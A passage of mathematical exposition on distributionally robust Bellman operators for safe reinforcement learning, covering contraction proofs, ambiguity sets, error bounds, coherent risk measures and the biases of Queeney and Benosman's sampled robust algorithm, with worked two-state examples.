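For the best-action version, we also need to know that taking a minimum over actions cannot widen the gap. Let $a_2$ be the cheapest action under $Q_2$. Then

$$\min_{a'} Q_1(s',a') \le Q_1(s',a_2) \le Q_2(s',a_2) + d = \min_{a'} Q_2(s',a') + d,$$

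and exchanging the tables again completes the argument. (With infinitely many actions, a nearly cheapest action does the same job.) For reward, the infimum over rows and the maximum over actions follow by changing signs. Grand-Clément treats a reward operator that chooses the policy first and the worst kernel second, and the same argument works with one optimisation inside the other.

In safe reinforcement learning, the proof applies separately to the robust cost operator and the robust reward operator of a given policy. Queeney and Benosman rely on this when they learn the two Q functions by temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate toward a one-step target computed from an observed transition. The proof covers only policy evaluation. The search for a better policy within the cost budget need not approach a fixed point, and a guarantee for that step needs a separate argument.

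### Blackwell's conditions

The statistician David Blackwell published another route to the same result in 1965. An operator on bounded functions is a contraction with modulus $\gamma$ if it has two properties:

- Monotonicity: if $Q_1 \le Q_2$ in every entry, then $\mathcal{T}Q_1 \le \mathcal{T}Q_2$ in every entry.
- Discounting: adding a constant $k \ge 0$ to every entry of $Q$ raises every entry of $\mathcal{T}Q$ by at most $\gamma k$.

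Lecture notes from MIT derive the contraction from these conditions. No entry of $Q_1$ exceeds the matching entry of $Q_2$ by more than $d$, so $Q_1 \le Q_2 + d$. Monotonicity gives $\mathcal{T}Q_1 \le \mathcal{T}(Q_2 + d)$, and discounting gives $\mathcal{T}(Q_2 + d) \le \mathcal{T}Q_2 + \gamma d$. Swapping $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives $\mathcal{T}Q_2 \le \mathcal{T}Q_1 + \gamma d$.

The robust operator satisfies both conditions. Raising an entry of $Q$ cannot lower the expectation under any row, so it cannot lower the supremum. Adding $k$ to every entry adds exactly $k$ to the expectation under every row, because the row sums to one. The supremum then also rises by $k$, and the discount turns this into

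$$\mathcal{T}(Q + k) = \mathcal{T}Q + \gamma k.$$

The tables $Q$ and $Q + k$ are $k$ apart, and the robust operator maps them to tables exactly $\gamma k$ apart, so no modulus smaller than $\gamma$ is possible. In the two-state process with $\gamma = 0.9$, the operator sends (0, 0) to (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.9), so a distance of 1 becomes 0.9. This calculation does not depend on the ambiguity set. A more cautious set raises the costs at the fixed point, but it changes neither the guaranteed rate of convergence nor the worst possible rate.

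### What the proof requires

The discount factor must be below 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the operator keeps two tables that differ by a constant the same distance apart, so undiscounted problems need other methods.

The functions must also be bounded, since otherwise the sup-norm distance between them can be infinite. Any table over finitely many states and actions is bounded, but in a continuous space a cost such as the squared distance from a track may grow without limit. If the cost per step lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the operator maps bounded functions to bounded functions, and its fixed point lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

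In continuous spaces, the functions must also be measurable, which roughly means regular enough to integrate. The operator's output must be measurable too, or the operator couldn't be applied again. A supremum over uncountably many rows may not be measurable, even when the expectation under each row is a measurable function of the state. The usual remedy, which finite tables don't need, is to assume that the costs and the ambiguity sets vary continuously.

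Every member of the ambiguity set must be a probability distribution. Its entries must be non-negative for the operator to be monotone, and they must sum to one so that adding a constant $k$ to the value function adds $\gamma k$ to the operator's output. A set of distributions over kernels meets this requirement automatically, because averaging the kernels' rows gives another probability distribution.

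The uncertainty set must also not depend on the current table. The proof applies a single row to both tables, which is valid only if that row belongs to the set in both cases. If a designer widened the radius wherever the estimated cost was high, the set would depend on the table and the proof would no longer apply.

### Convexity, radius and rectangularity

The set of possible transition probabilities need not be convex for the operator to be a contraction. Suppose the floor is either dry or wet, so the chance of going from Safe to Unsafe is either 0.1 or 0.6. The supremum over these two rows is the larger of two numbers, and the same proof works. Grand-Clément points out that adding the intermediate rows would not change the operator for a fixed policy, because a linear function has the same supremum over a set and over its convex hull (all weighted averages of its members).

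The operator is also a contraction when the radius is large. With a total-variation radius of 1, the ambiguity set contains every distribution, and the operator becomes the cost plus $\gamma$ times the largest value in the table. In the two-state process, the fixed point is then 9 from Safe and 10 from Unsafe. These values reflect only the possibility that the process enters Unsafe immediately and stays there, so they are useless for judging a policy. The iteration still converges to them, and each application multiplies the error by at most 0.9.

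Rectangularity is the unnecessary condition that authors most often assume when they state the contraction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, correctly states the contraction for sets that are independent across state-action pairs, but Grand-Clément proves it for any compact set of kernels and remarks that rectangularity is not needed there.

Suppose only two kernels are possible. Under the first, the chance of being Unsafe at the next step is 0.2 from Safe and 0.5 from Unsafe. Under the second, it is 0.1 from Safe and 0.6 from Unsafe. This set is not rectangular, because choosing 0.2 for Safe rules out 0.6 for Unsafe. But the operator computes each state's entry separately, so it uses 0.2 for Safe and 0.6 for Unsafe. These are the worst rows from the total-variation example, so applying the operator repeatedly again converges to 2.8125 for Safe and 4.375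 for Unsafe.

Neither kernel combines those two chances. If the environment keeps one kernel throughout, the cost from Safe is at most 2.466, so the fixed point overstates the worst case. If the environment can switch kernels at every step, it can use the first in Safe and the second in Unsafe, and the cost is then 2.8125. Rectangularity therefore matters for what the fixed point means, though not for the contraction. Iyengar (2002) proves in *Robust dynamic programming* that all the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust case if the set of measures attached to each policy is rectangular. Those results cover both what the fixed point means and how to compute it, which may be why later authors assume rectangularity for both. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) treats the meaning as a separate problem, and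 the answer depends on what the agent and its adversary can observe and choose.

### Rows that are not probability distributions

The ambiguity set must contain only true probability distributions, and this requirement is easy to break when a learner does not know the nominal kernel. A natural way to describe the set is to add a perturbation $x$ to the nominal row $p$ and limit the size of $x$. But $p + x$ must be non-negative and sum to one, and the learner cannot check that both conditions hold without knowing $p$.

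Suppose it drops both conditions and allows every perturbation whose entries have absolute values summing to at most $r$. The worst perturbation puts all of $r$ on the entry of $V$ with the largest absolute value, with a matching sign, and the update becomes

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \big( p \cdot V + r \|V\|_\infty \big).$$

For a table with the same value $k > 0$ everywhere, the bracket equals $(1+r)k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r = 0.2$, the update multiplies the distance between this table and the table of zeros by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, so it moves the two tables further apart.

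In the two-state process this operator has no fixed point. If $V$ were a fixed point with smallest entry $m$, then non-negative costs would imply $m \ge 0.9\,(m + 0.2\,\|V\|_\infty)$, and hence $m \ge 1.8\,\|V\|_\infty$. No entry can exceed the norm, so $V$ would have to be zero everywhere, but the operator does not map zero to itself. Applying the operator 50 times, starting from zeros, gives a cost of about 215 from Safe, although the true cost can never exceed 10.

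Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, study learning with sets of this kind, which they call proxy regions. In their main examples they keep the condition that the perturbation sums to zero and drop only the bounds on individual entries, so the perturbed row sums to one but may contain negative numbers.

Preserving the row's sum fixes the behaviour on constant functions, but the operator can still increase the distance between some functions. Take the corridor row (0.7, 0.3, 0) with perturbations of total size 0.2, and compare the tables (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which differ by 1 in every entry. For (2, 2, 0), the worst perturbation subtracts 0.1 from Crash, whose probability is already 0, and adds it to Clear. The result, (0.8, 0.3, −0.1), is not a probability distribution, and it gives a value of 2.2. Any allowed perturbation gives 1 for the constant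 table. After discounting, the outputs are 1.08 apart, which is more than the original distance of 1.

The monotonicity condition fails here. Raising the cost of Crash from 0 to 1 in the table (2, 2, 0) lowers the supposed worst-case expectation from 2.2 to 2.1, because Crash has a negative probability.

Roy and colleagues measure the damage by a number $\beta$, the greatest distance from any perturbation in the proxy region to the nearest one that yields a true distribution. The distance is the sum of absolute differences, and $\beta$ is the largest such value over all states and actions. Every proxy row is then a true row plus an error of total size at most $\beta$. The true row contributes a factor of at most 1 and the error at most $\beta$, so the operator has modulus $\gamma(1+\beta)$ whenever this is below 1. Under that condition, and with suitable step sizes, they prove that their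 robust Q-learning converges to a table $Q'$ with

$$\|Q' - Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\gamma\beta}{1 - \gamma(1+\beta)}\, \|Q^*\|_\infty,$$

where $Q^*$ is the optimal robust Q function for the true set.

The condition is demanding, since it requires $\beta$ to be below 0.111 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and below about 0.0101 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The guarantee can be weak even when the condition holds. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the error may be as large as 82 percent of the largest entry of $Q^*$, and $\beta = 0.01$ still allows about 10 percent. In the corridor, $\beta$ is 0.2, so the theorem applies only for discount factors below 0.833. Wang and Zou object that the condition rules out discount factors close to 1. They avoid it by using the contamination set, where mixing any estimated distribution with any other distribution always gives a valid probability distribution.

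If $\beta = 0$, the proxy region causes no error. Roy and colleagues explain that this happens when every nominal row is far enough from the boundary of the set of probability distributions. The two-state process just meets this condition with perturbations of total size 0.2, since its smallest transition probability is 0.1. Larger processes rarely meet it. A robot, for example, can reach only a few states in one step, so all the others have a nominal probability of zero. A designer who knows which states are unreachable can exclude them from the perturbations, but this again requires some knowledge of the kernel.

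A modulus above 1 does not prove that learning will diverge. In the corridor, the stretching occurs with tables that give Crash the lowest cost, and an iteration that never produces such tables may still converge. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2020) gives some evidence of this for a related method with an approximate set. Its proof also needs an extra assumption on the discount factor, but the algorithm converged in experiments that violated it.

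### Error bounds

If the uncertainty set contains only valid probability distributions, the robust operator has a unique fixed point $Q^*$ by Banach's theorem. After $k$ applications, the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error, the same bound as for the ordinary operator.

The rule for when to stop iterating also carries over. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $Q$ to $Q^*$ is at most the distance from $Q$ to $\mathcal{T}Q$ plus the distance from $\mathcal{T}Q$ to $\mathcal{T}Q^* = Q^*$, and the latter is at most $\gamma \|Q - Q^*\|_\infty$. Solving for the error gives

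$$\|Q - Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\|\mathcal{T}Q - Q\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the *residual*, the largest change that applying the operator once more would make. The figures below are for the robust two-state process, whose fixed point is (2.8125, 4.375).

| Applications | Safe | Unsafe | Actual error | Geometric bound | Residual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.375 | 4.375 | 10.000 |
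| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.375 | 3.938 | 5.400 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 1.540 | 2.835 | 3.544 | 3.564 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 1.896 | 2.479 | 3.189 | 2.741 |

Successive applications multiply the error by 0.77, 0.84 and 0.87. The factor then approaches 0.9, because the remaining error becomes nearly the same in both states and the operator multiplies a constant error by exactly $\gamma$. The geometric bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 58 applications, but 56 are enough. For the nominal process, the numbers were 55 and 49. The robust iteration takes longer only because it starts further from its fixed point.

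Stopping early can be dangerous when the table holds safety costs. If the costs are non-negative and the iteration starts from zeros, monotonicity makes every table at least as large as the one before, so all of them underestimate the robust cost. The value from Safe first exceeds the budget of 2 at the 14th application. Someone who stopped after three would get 0.407 and approve a policy whose robust cost is 2.8125. Adding the residual bound gives a valid upper limit of 3.148, which is over the budget, so the policy has not yet passed the test. The iteration can also start from 10, the highest possible cost, in both states. The values then fall towards the fixed point and never go below it.

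Errors in the operator itself obey a similar bound. Suppose a learner uses an estimated operator $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$, which is also a contraction with modulus $\gamma$ and has the fixed point $\hat{Q}$. If $\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^*$ and $\mathcal{T}Q^*$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|\hat{Q} - Q^*\|_\infty \le \|\hat{\mathcal{T}}\hat{Q} - \hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^*\|_\infty + \|\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^* - \mathcal{T}Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma \|\hat{Q} - Q^*\|_\infty + \varepsilon,$$

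and so the fixed points are at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ apart. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) uses this inequality to turn the problem of estimating a robust Q function into the simpler one of estimating a single application of the operator. The operator has to be accurate only at $Q^*$, and the size of that error depends on whether the set uses total variation, chi-square or Kullback-Leibler.

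In the robust two-state process, suppose the learner underestimates both chances of being Unsafe by 0.01. The two cost values differ by 1.5625, so applying the operator once at the true fixed point gives a result that is too low by $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1.5625 = 0.0141$. Under the bound, the error in the final answer can be at most ten times as large, or 0.141. The robust cost from Safe falls by that full amount, from 2.8125 to 2.672, because the error is the same in both states and nothing cancels.

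Numerical error in the inner problem accumulates in the same way. If a solver finds the worst-case expectation only to within $\delta$ at each state and action, each application of the operator adds an error of up to $\gamma\delta$, and the total error approaches at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $9\delta$, so an error of up to 0.001 in the inner problem adds an error of at most 0.009 to the result.

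An approximate table can also be used to find a bad kernel for testing a policy. For a compact rectangular set, Grand-Clément proves that if the table is within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point, the worst kernel for that table gives a value within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true worst case from every starting state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this bound is $18\varepsilon$, but the actual gap can be much smaller. In the two-state process, applying the operator once to a table of zeros gives (0, 1), which is still off by 3.375 but already ranks Unsafe above Safe, and that is enough to identify the exact worst kernel.

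## Risk measures over transition models as distributionally robust operators

A worst case over a set of transition rows ignores how plausible each row is. Queeney and Benosman instead start from a distribution over possible rows and use a risk measure, a rule that turns a random cost into a single number, to set how much weight the bad rows get. For the risk measures they choose, the result is a distributionally robust Bellman operator that can be applied without searching for a worst row.

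### A distribution over rows

Let $\mu_{s,a}$ be the distribution over rows at state $s$ and action $a$, with rows drawn independently across state-action pairs. In the two-state process, suppose the floor is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1. On a dry floor, the probabilities of being Unsafe at the next step have their nominal values, 0.1 from Safe and 0.5 from Unsafe. On a wet floor, they are 0.6 from Safe and 1 from Unsafe.

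The expected future cost now depends on which row is drawn, so it is a random variable. The operator applies a risk measure $\rho$ to it:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{c}^{\pi,\rho} Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho_{p \sim \mu_{s,a}}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\,Q(s',a')\,\big] \Big).$$

The two expectations average over the ordinary randomness of the next state and action, so the risk measure acts only on the uncertainty about the row. For reward, the operator uses $\rho^+(Z) = -\rho(-Z)$, which guards against low values instead of high ones.

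A risk measure is *coherent* if it has four properties:

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ under every row, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + k) = \rho(Z) + k$ for any constant $k$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(tZ) = t\rho(Z)$ for any $t \ge 0$.
- Convexity: $\rho(\lambda Z + (1-\lambda)Z') \le \lambda\rho(Z) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Z')$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The mean and the maximum have all four properties. Value-at-risk, a quantile of the cost, is not convex. If two independent costs each equal 10 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, the 95th percentile of each is 0, but their average is at least 5 with probability 0.078, so the 95th percentile of the average is 5.

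### Conditional value-at-risk and the Wang transform

Queeney and Benosman use coherent measures that are also *distortion* risk measures. Such a measure has a non-decreasing function $g$ with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$, which it applies to the probability of exceeding each cost level. For a non-negative cost,

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^\infty g\big(\mathbb{P}(Z > z)\big)\, dz.$$

A distortion risk measure equals the mean when $g(u) = u$, and it is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave. A concave $g$ lies on or above the diagonal, so the measure overstates the probability of high costs and is never below the mean.

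*Conditional value-at-risk* is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and its distortion function is $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha, 1)$. The *Wang transform* uses

$$g_\eta(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big), \qquad \eta \ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the cost is normally distributed, the Wang transform adds $\eta$ standard deviations to its mean.

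When the cost takes only two values, as in the floor example, the formula reduces to the lower value plus $g(p)$ times the difference, where $p$ is the probability of the higher value. For conditional value-at-risk over the worst half, $g(0.1) = 0.2$, so the operator doubles the probability of a wet floor from 0.1 to 0.2. The chances of being Unsafe become 0.2 from Safe and 0.6 from Unsafe. These are also the worst rows in the total-variation ball of radius 0.1, so the cost from Safe is again 2.8125. The Wang transform with $\eta = 0.75$ raises the probability of a wet floor to 0.298 and the cost from Safe to 3.50. With the plain mean, the cost is 2.11.

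The two measures differ more on rare events. If a wet floor had probability 0.001, conditional value-at-risk over the worst half would still double that probability, while the Wang transform would multiply it by almost ten.

### Why this is a robust operator

The derivation has three steps. First, positive homogeneity moves the discount factor inside the risk measure, and translation invariance moves the immediate cost inside as well. This gives

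$$(\mathcal{T}_{c}^{\pi,\rho} Q)(s,a) = \rho_{p \sim \mu_{s,a}}\big( (\mathcal{T}_{c}^{\pi,p} Q)(s,a) \big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_{c}^{\pi,p}$ is the ordinary Bellman operator under row $p$. The operator therefore equals the risk of the ordinary Bellman target, and this is the form that the sampled algorithm uses.

Second, a coherent risk measure is a worst-case average. Grand-Clément states this duality for a finite number of outcomes, where the risk of any random variable is its worst expectation over a fixed convex, compact set of probability distributions. For conditional value-at-risk, the set $\mathcal{M}_{s,a}$ contains every distribution $\beta$ that gives each row at most $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. The highest average under this cap comes from putting as much weight as possible on the highest-cost rows until the total reaches 1, which gives the average over the worst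 fraction $\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the floor example allows any probability of a wet floor from 0 to 0.2. For a general $g$, no $\beta$ in the set can assign a group of rows a probability greater than $g(u)$, where $u$ is the group's probability under $\mu_{s,a}$. This follows from applying the duality to a variable that equals 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere.

Third, the mixture-kernel reduction replaces the average over $\beta$ with the mixture row $\bar p_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \beta}[p]$, which gives

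$$(\mathcal{T}_{c}^{\pi,\rho} Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{\beta \in \mathcal{M}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \bar p_\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\,Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

The earlier proof applies to this form, so the operator is a contraction with modulus $\gamma$.

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove that the Bellman operator is a contraction for any monotone, translation-invariant risk measure, even one that is not coherent, because these two properties imply Blackwell's two conditions. Value-at-risk therefore also gives a contraction, but no ambiguity set reproduces it, because a supremum of expectations is always convex and value-at-risk is not.

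Reweighting cannot give probability to a row that $\mu_{s,a}$ rules out. If $\mu_{s,a}$ excludes wet floors because the designer never considered them, no choice of $\rho$ will protect against them. Queeney and Benosman list this dependence on the chosen $\mu$ and $\rho$ as a limitation.

### Kernels drawn once and kernels redrawn

In their Theorem 1, Queeney and Benosman state what a policy gains from this operator. They prove that the safe learning problem with risk measures is equivalent to

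$$\max_\pi \inf_{\beta \in \mathcal{M}^+} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \beta}\big[J_{p,r}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\beta \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \beta}\big[J_{p,c}(\pi)\big] \le B.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^+$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the ambiguity sets for reward and cost, built from the sets at the individual state-action pairs, and $J_{p,c}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost under the kernel $p$. Read literally, the constraint describes a kernel that is drawn once from $\beta$ and fixed for the whole trajectory. The operator instead applies the risk measure again at every step, which can give a different value.

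A two-state example from Benyamine and colleagues makes the difference easy to calculate. The process begins in Start. At each step it remains there with probability $X$ and otherwise moves to End, where it stays. $X$ is unknown and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and there is only one action. Benyamine and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each step in Start and set $\gamma = 1/2$. The figures below are new calculations, with the reward treated as a cost and $\gamma = 0.9$.

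If $X$ is drawn once, the cost from Start is $1/(1 - 0.9X)$, and its average over $X$ is $\ln(10)/0.9 = 2.558$. If $X$ is redrawn at every step, the average cost depends only on the mean of $X$, 0.5, and equals $1/(1 - 0.45) = 1.818$.

For conditional value-at-risk over the worst half, the worst reweighting makes $X$ uniform between 0.5 and 1. Drawing $X$ once from this distribution gives an average cost of $(2/0.9)\ln(5.5) = 3.788$, while redrawing it at every step gives $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.75) = 3.077$.

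| | All values of $X$ | Worst half of the values |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ drawn once | 2.558 | 3.788 |
| $X$ redrawn at every step | 1.818 | 3.077 |
| Fixed point of the operator | 1.818 | 3.077 |

The fixed point matches the redrawn kernel in both columns. With a budget of 3.5, a policy could meet the budget under the operator but exceed it under the literal reading of the theorem.

The readings differ because a process can return to a state. When $X$ is drawn once, remaining in Start for several steps is evidence that $X$ is high, so the process will probably remain longer. The probability of still being there after five steps is $1/6$ if $X$ is drawn once and $1/32$ if it is redrawn. This evidence does not affect the operator, which uses the same $\mu_{s,a}$ at every visit.

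Redrawing can also give the higher cost. Suppose the cost of 1 applies to each step in End instead, as when a robot suffers permanent damage. The worst half is now the low values of $X$. The worst-half cost from Start is 8.671 if $X$ is drawn once and 8.710 if it is redrawn, so the operator slightly overstates the cost when $X$ is drawn once.

The two readings agree if no trajectory visits the same state-action pair twice and the rows at different pairs are independent, because the process then uses each row at most once. A problem with a fixed number of steps satisfies the first condition if the state includes the time. The second condition fails if a wet floor affects every corridor on the same day.

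Earlier work on distributionally robust decision processes assumes that the environment redraws the transition kernel repeatedly. In Xu and Mannor's model, as Grand-Clément describes it, the environment draws a new kernel independently at each period, and the agent does not observe which one. Xu and Mannor distinguish a stationary version, in which the adversary chooses one distribution for all periods, from a non-stationary version, in which it may choose a different distribution each time. Both versions redraw the kernel when the process returns to a state, so "stationary" refers only to the distribution. According to Benyamine and colleagues, Xu and Mannor proved that the two versions have the same optimal values and policies.

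Under redrawing, the expected cost depends only on the mean kernel at each step, as Grand-Clément proves by induction over the length of the history. The fixed point in the theorem is then the policy's highest cost over the set of mixture kernels that the mixture rows generate. This set is rectangular, so a single kernel in it can contain all the worst rows (or come arbitrarily close to them).

The guarantee therefore covers an environment that redraws its kernel at each step from any distribution in the ambiguity set. It also covers an environment that keeps one kernel permanently, as long as that kernel is in the mixture set. In the example, the mixture set contains every staying probability $X$ from 0.25 to 0.75. The cost rises with $X$, so it is at most 3.077 for any fixed $X$ up to 0.75. A value drawn from the original distribution exceeds 0.75 one time in four, and at $X = 0.9$ the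 cost is 5.26.

This limit matters for the applications that motivate the method. A robot moved from the laboratory to a warehouse stays on one floor surface, which is closer to drawing the transition model once than to redrawing it at each step. Independent gusts of wind are a better fit for redrawing.

For a fixed policy, a designer with a simulator can estimate the drawn-once cost by drawing many kernels, measuring the policy's cost under each and averaging the worst half. Finding the best policy is much harder. Benyamine and colleagues cite proofs that maximising the average return over a kernel drawn once is NP-hard, even with two possible kernels, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

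### Risk measures of the whole return

One could try to solve this problem by applying a different risk measure to the policy's expected return over the whole trajectory, with the kernel as the only source of randomness, and looking for a Bellman equation that calculates the result. Benyamine and colleagues determine when such an equation exists for *law-invariant* risk measures, which depend only on the probability distribution of the return. They require the risk of the return to be a fixed point of the corresponding Bellman operator in every finite problem where the kernel's rows at different states are independent and the distribution over kernels has convex support.

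Very few risk measures meet this requirement. Among non-constant, monotone, law-invariant measures, only the essential infimum and the essential supremum meet it when the kernel is drawn once. These are the lowest and highest returns, ignoring events of probability zero, and they correspond to worst-case and best-case planning. When the kernel is redrawn, the expectation also meets the requirement. If continuity in the Wasserstein distance replaces monotonicity, only the expectation meets it when the kernel is redrawn, and no measure does when the kernel is drawn once.

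The proof first shows that the Bellman equation requires $\rho$ to be positively homogeneous and additive for independent variables. Conditional value-at-risk is not additive in this sense. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent costs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The worst half of each has mean 0.75, and these means add up to 1.5, but the worst half of $X + Y$ has mean 1.333, because the two costs are seldom both high. Benyamine and colleagues then use a theorem that any monotone, additive measure is a mixture of entropic risk measures, which are logarithms of average exponentials. Homogeneity rules out all of these except the two extremes and the mean, and a further argument rules out mixtures of the three. The Start and End example rules out the mean for kernels drawn once.

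At first sight this contradicts the previous derivation, where conditional value-at-risk has a valid Bellman equation. The difference is that Queeney and Benosman never apply the measure to the whole cost. They apply it at each step to a quantity that already contains the risk-adjusted value of later steps:

$$c_0 + \gamma\,\rho\big(c_1 + \gamma\,\rho(c_2 + \cdots)\big),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and the expectations over states and actions are left out. This is a *nested* risk measure. It satisfies a Bellman equation by construction, and it falls outside the theorems because it is not law-invariant.

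Without discounting, if one uncertain row determines both uniform costs, $X$ and $Y$, the risk measure acts once on their sum and gives 1.333. If one row determines $X$ and a later row determines $Y$, the measure acts twice and gives 1.5. The total cost has the same distribution in both cases, but the nested value depends on when the uncertainty is resolved.

This makes the robust Q function harder to interpret. In the Start and End example, 3.077 is the expected cost if every draw of $X$ comes from the worst half, and even five such draws in a row have probability $1/32$. This differs from the average cost over the worst half of environments, which is 3.788 if $X$ is drawn once. If $X$ is redrawn, the cost given the whole sequence of draws has mean 1.818 and standard deviation 0.553. The mean of the worst half of any distribution is at most one standard deviation above the overall mean,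 so the average over the worst half of sequences is at most 2.371.

The essential supremum of the cost would give a guarantee that covers both kinds of uncertainty, since it is the ordinary worst case over all possible kernels. Here it includes the case $X = 1$ and equals 10, the highest possible cost. As alternatives for kernels drawn once, Benyamine and colleagues suggest adding variables to the state, which may restore a Bellman equation, or improving the policy directly by gradient descent.

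### The sampled algorithm

The practical advantage of distortion risk measures is that sorting is enough to estimate them. Queeney and Benosman draw $n$ rows from $\mu_{s,a}$, calculate the ordinary Bellman target for each, sort the cost targets from highest to lowest, and give the $i$-th one the weight

$$w_i = g\Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big) - g\Big(\frac{i-1}{n}\Big).$$

They sort reward targets from lowest to highest. Their experiments use five samples and the Wang transform with $\eta = 0.75$, for which the formula gives weights of about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. For sorted cost targets of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 2, the weighted sum is 7.27 and the mean is 5.4. Conditional value-at-risk over the worst half would use weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, leaving out the two lowest targets.

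The algorithm does not need a separate simulator for each row. It takes a transition from $s$ to $s'$ that was observed in the single training environment and changes the next state to

$$f_x(s,s') = s + (s' - s)(1 + x),$$

with a separate random $x$ for each coordinate of the state. Each $x$ is uniform between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, so the average size of the change is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the observed movement. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a movement of 1 metre becomes a movement of between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. One update of the cost Q function then works as follows:

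1. Take a stored transition $(s, a, c, s')$ and draw $x_1, \ldots, x_n$.
2. Calculate the perturbed next states $\tilde s_i = f_{x_i}(s,s')$ and draw an action $a'_i$ from the policy at each.
3. Calculate the targets $c + \gamma Q(\tilde s_i, a'_i)$, sort them and form the weighted sum.
4. Adjust $Q(s,a)$ to reduce its squared distance from that sum.

The learner estimates the reward Q function in the same way and improves the policy with an ordinary safe learning algorithm. It draws new values of $x$ for every transition in every update, so, like the operator, it redraws the model at each step. Only the calculation of the target differs from ordinary safe learning. In the reported tests, this change raised the share of cases within the safety budget from 51 to 80 percent.

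The choice of $f_x$ limits which environments the method can represent. Because $f_x$ rescales observed movement, it has no effect when there is no movement. If a robot at rest stays at rest in training, it also does so under every perturbed model, so the method cannot represent a sideways push on it.

### Two biases in the sampled target

Queeney and Benosman note that each target $c + \gamma Q(s',a')$ is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary Bellman operator under its row. However, the weighted sum of sorted targets is a biased estimate of the risk measure because sorting is nonlinear. Two errors with opposite signs follow from the definitions.

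The first error comes from the order of the calculation. The operator averages over next states under each transition row, then takes the risk over rows. The algorithm takes the risk over perturbations for one observed next state, and averages over next states only later, across many updates. Because the risk measure is convex and homogeneous, the risk of an average is at most the average of the risks, so the algorithm overstates the cost.

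Suppose a robot at position 0 slips to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the cost value at position $y$ is $5 + 2y$. Any fixed perturbation $x$ lengthens or shortens both slips equally, so the average cost value is always 5 and there is no model risk. But with $\epsilon = 0.1$, conditional value-at-risk over the worst half, and a large number of perturbations, the sampled target averages 7.2 after a slip to the right and 3.2 after a slip to the left, or 5.2 overall. The algorithm in effect lengthens slips to the right and shortens slips to the left, which no single value of $x$ can do.

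The error disappears if the training environment is deterministic, since each state-action pair then has only one next state. It also disappears if the same perturbations are worst for every next state. Drawing more values of $x$ does not remove the error.

The error can be much larger if the algorithm draws a separate next state from each sampled row, as in the general formula of Queeney and Benosman. If the nominal kernel of the two-state process is known exactly, all the sampled rows are the same and the correct cost from Safe is 1.406. But sorting the sampled next states puts the Unsafe ones first, and with many samples, conditional value-at-risk over the worst half doubles their share. The chance that the next state is Unsafe becomes 0.2 from Safe and 1 from Unsafe, which raises the cost from Safe to 6.43. This happens because the risk measure is applied to the ordinary randomness of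 transitions, which the operator was supposed to average out.

The inflated operator is still a robust operator. Grand-Clément shows that applying conditional value-at-risk directly to the next state gives a robust operator whose ambiguity set contains every row with probabilities at most $1/\alpha$ times the nominal ones. When the rows are uncertain, the average row replaces the nominal one, and the resulting set contains all the mixture rows of the intended operator.

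The second error comes from using few samples. If the individual targets are exact, the estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true risk as $n$ grows. For finite $n$, it equals the risk measure applied to the observed frequencies. A distortion risk measure with concave $g$ is a concave function of the probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate is, on average, at most the true risk. The sampled algorithm therefore tends to understate tail risk.

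For a cost that is uniform between 0 and 1, the Wang transform with $\eta = 0.75$ is 0.702, while the five-sample estimate averages 0.657. The estimate includes 78 percent of the intended margin above the mean of 0.5. The shortfall is greater for rare models. If a wet floor has probability 0.1, five draws miss it 59 percent of the time, and the sorted weights give it 0.210 on average instead of 0.298. If the learner averages correctly over next states under each row, it converges to a cost from Safe of 2.88 instead of 3.50. With a budget of 3, it would approve a policy that exceeds the budget under the exact operator.

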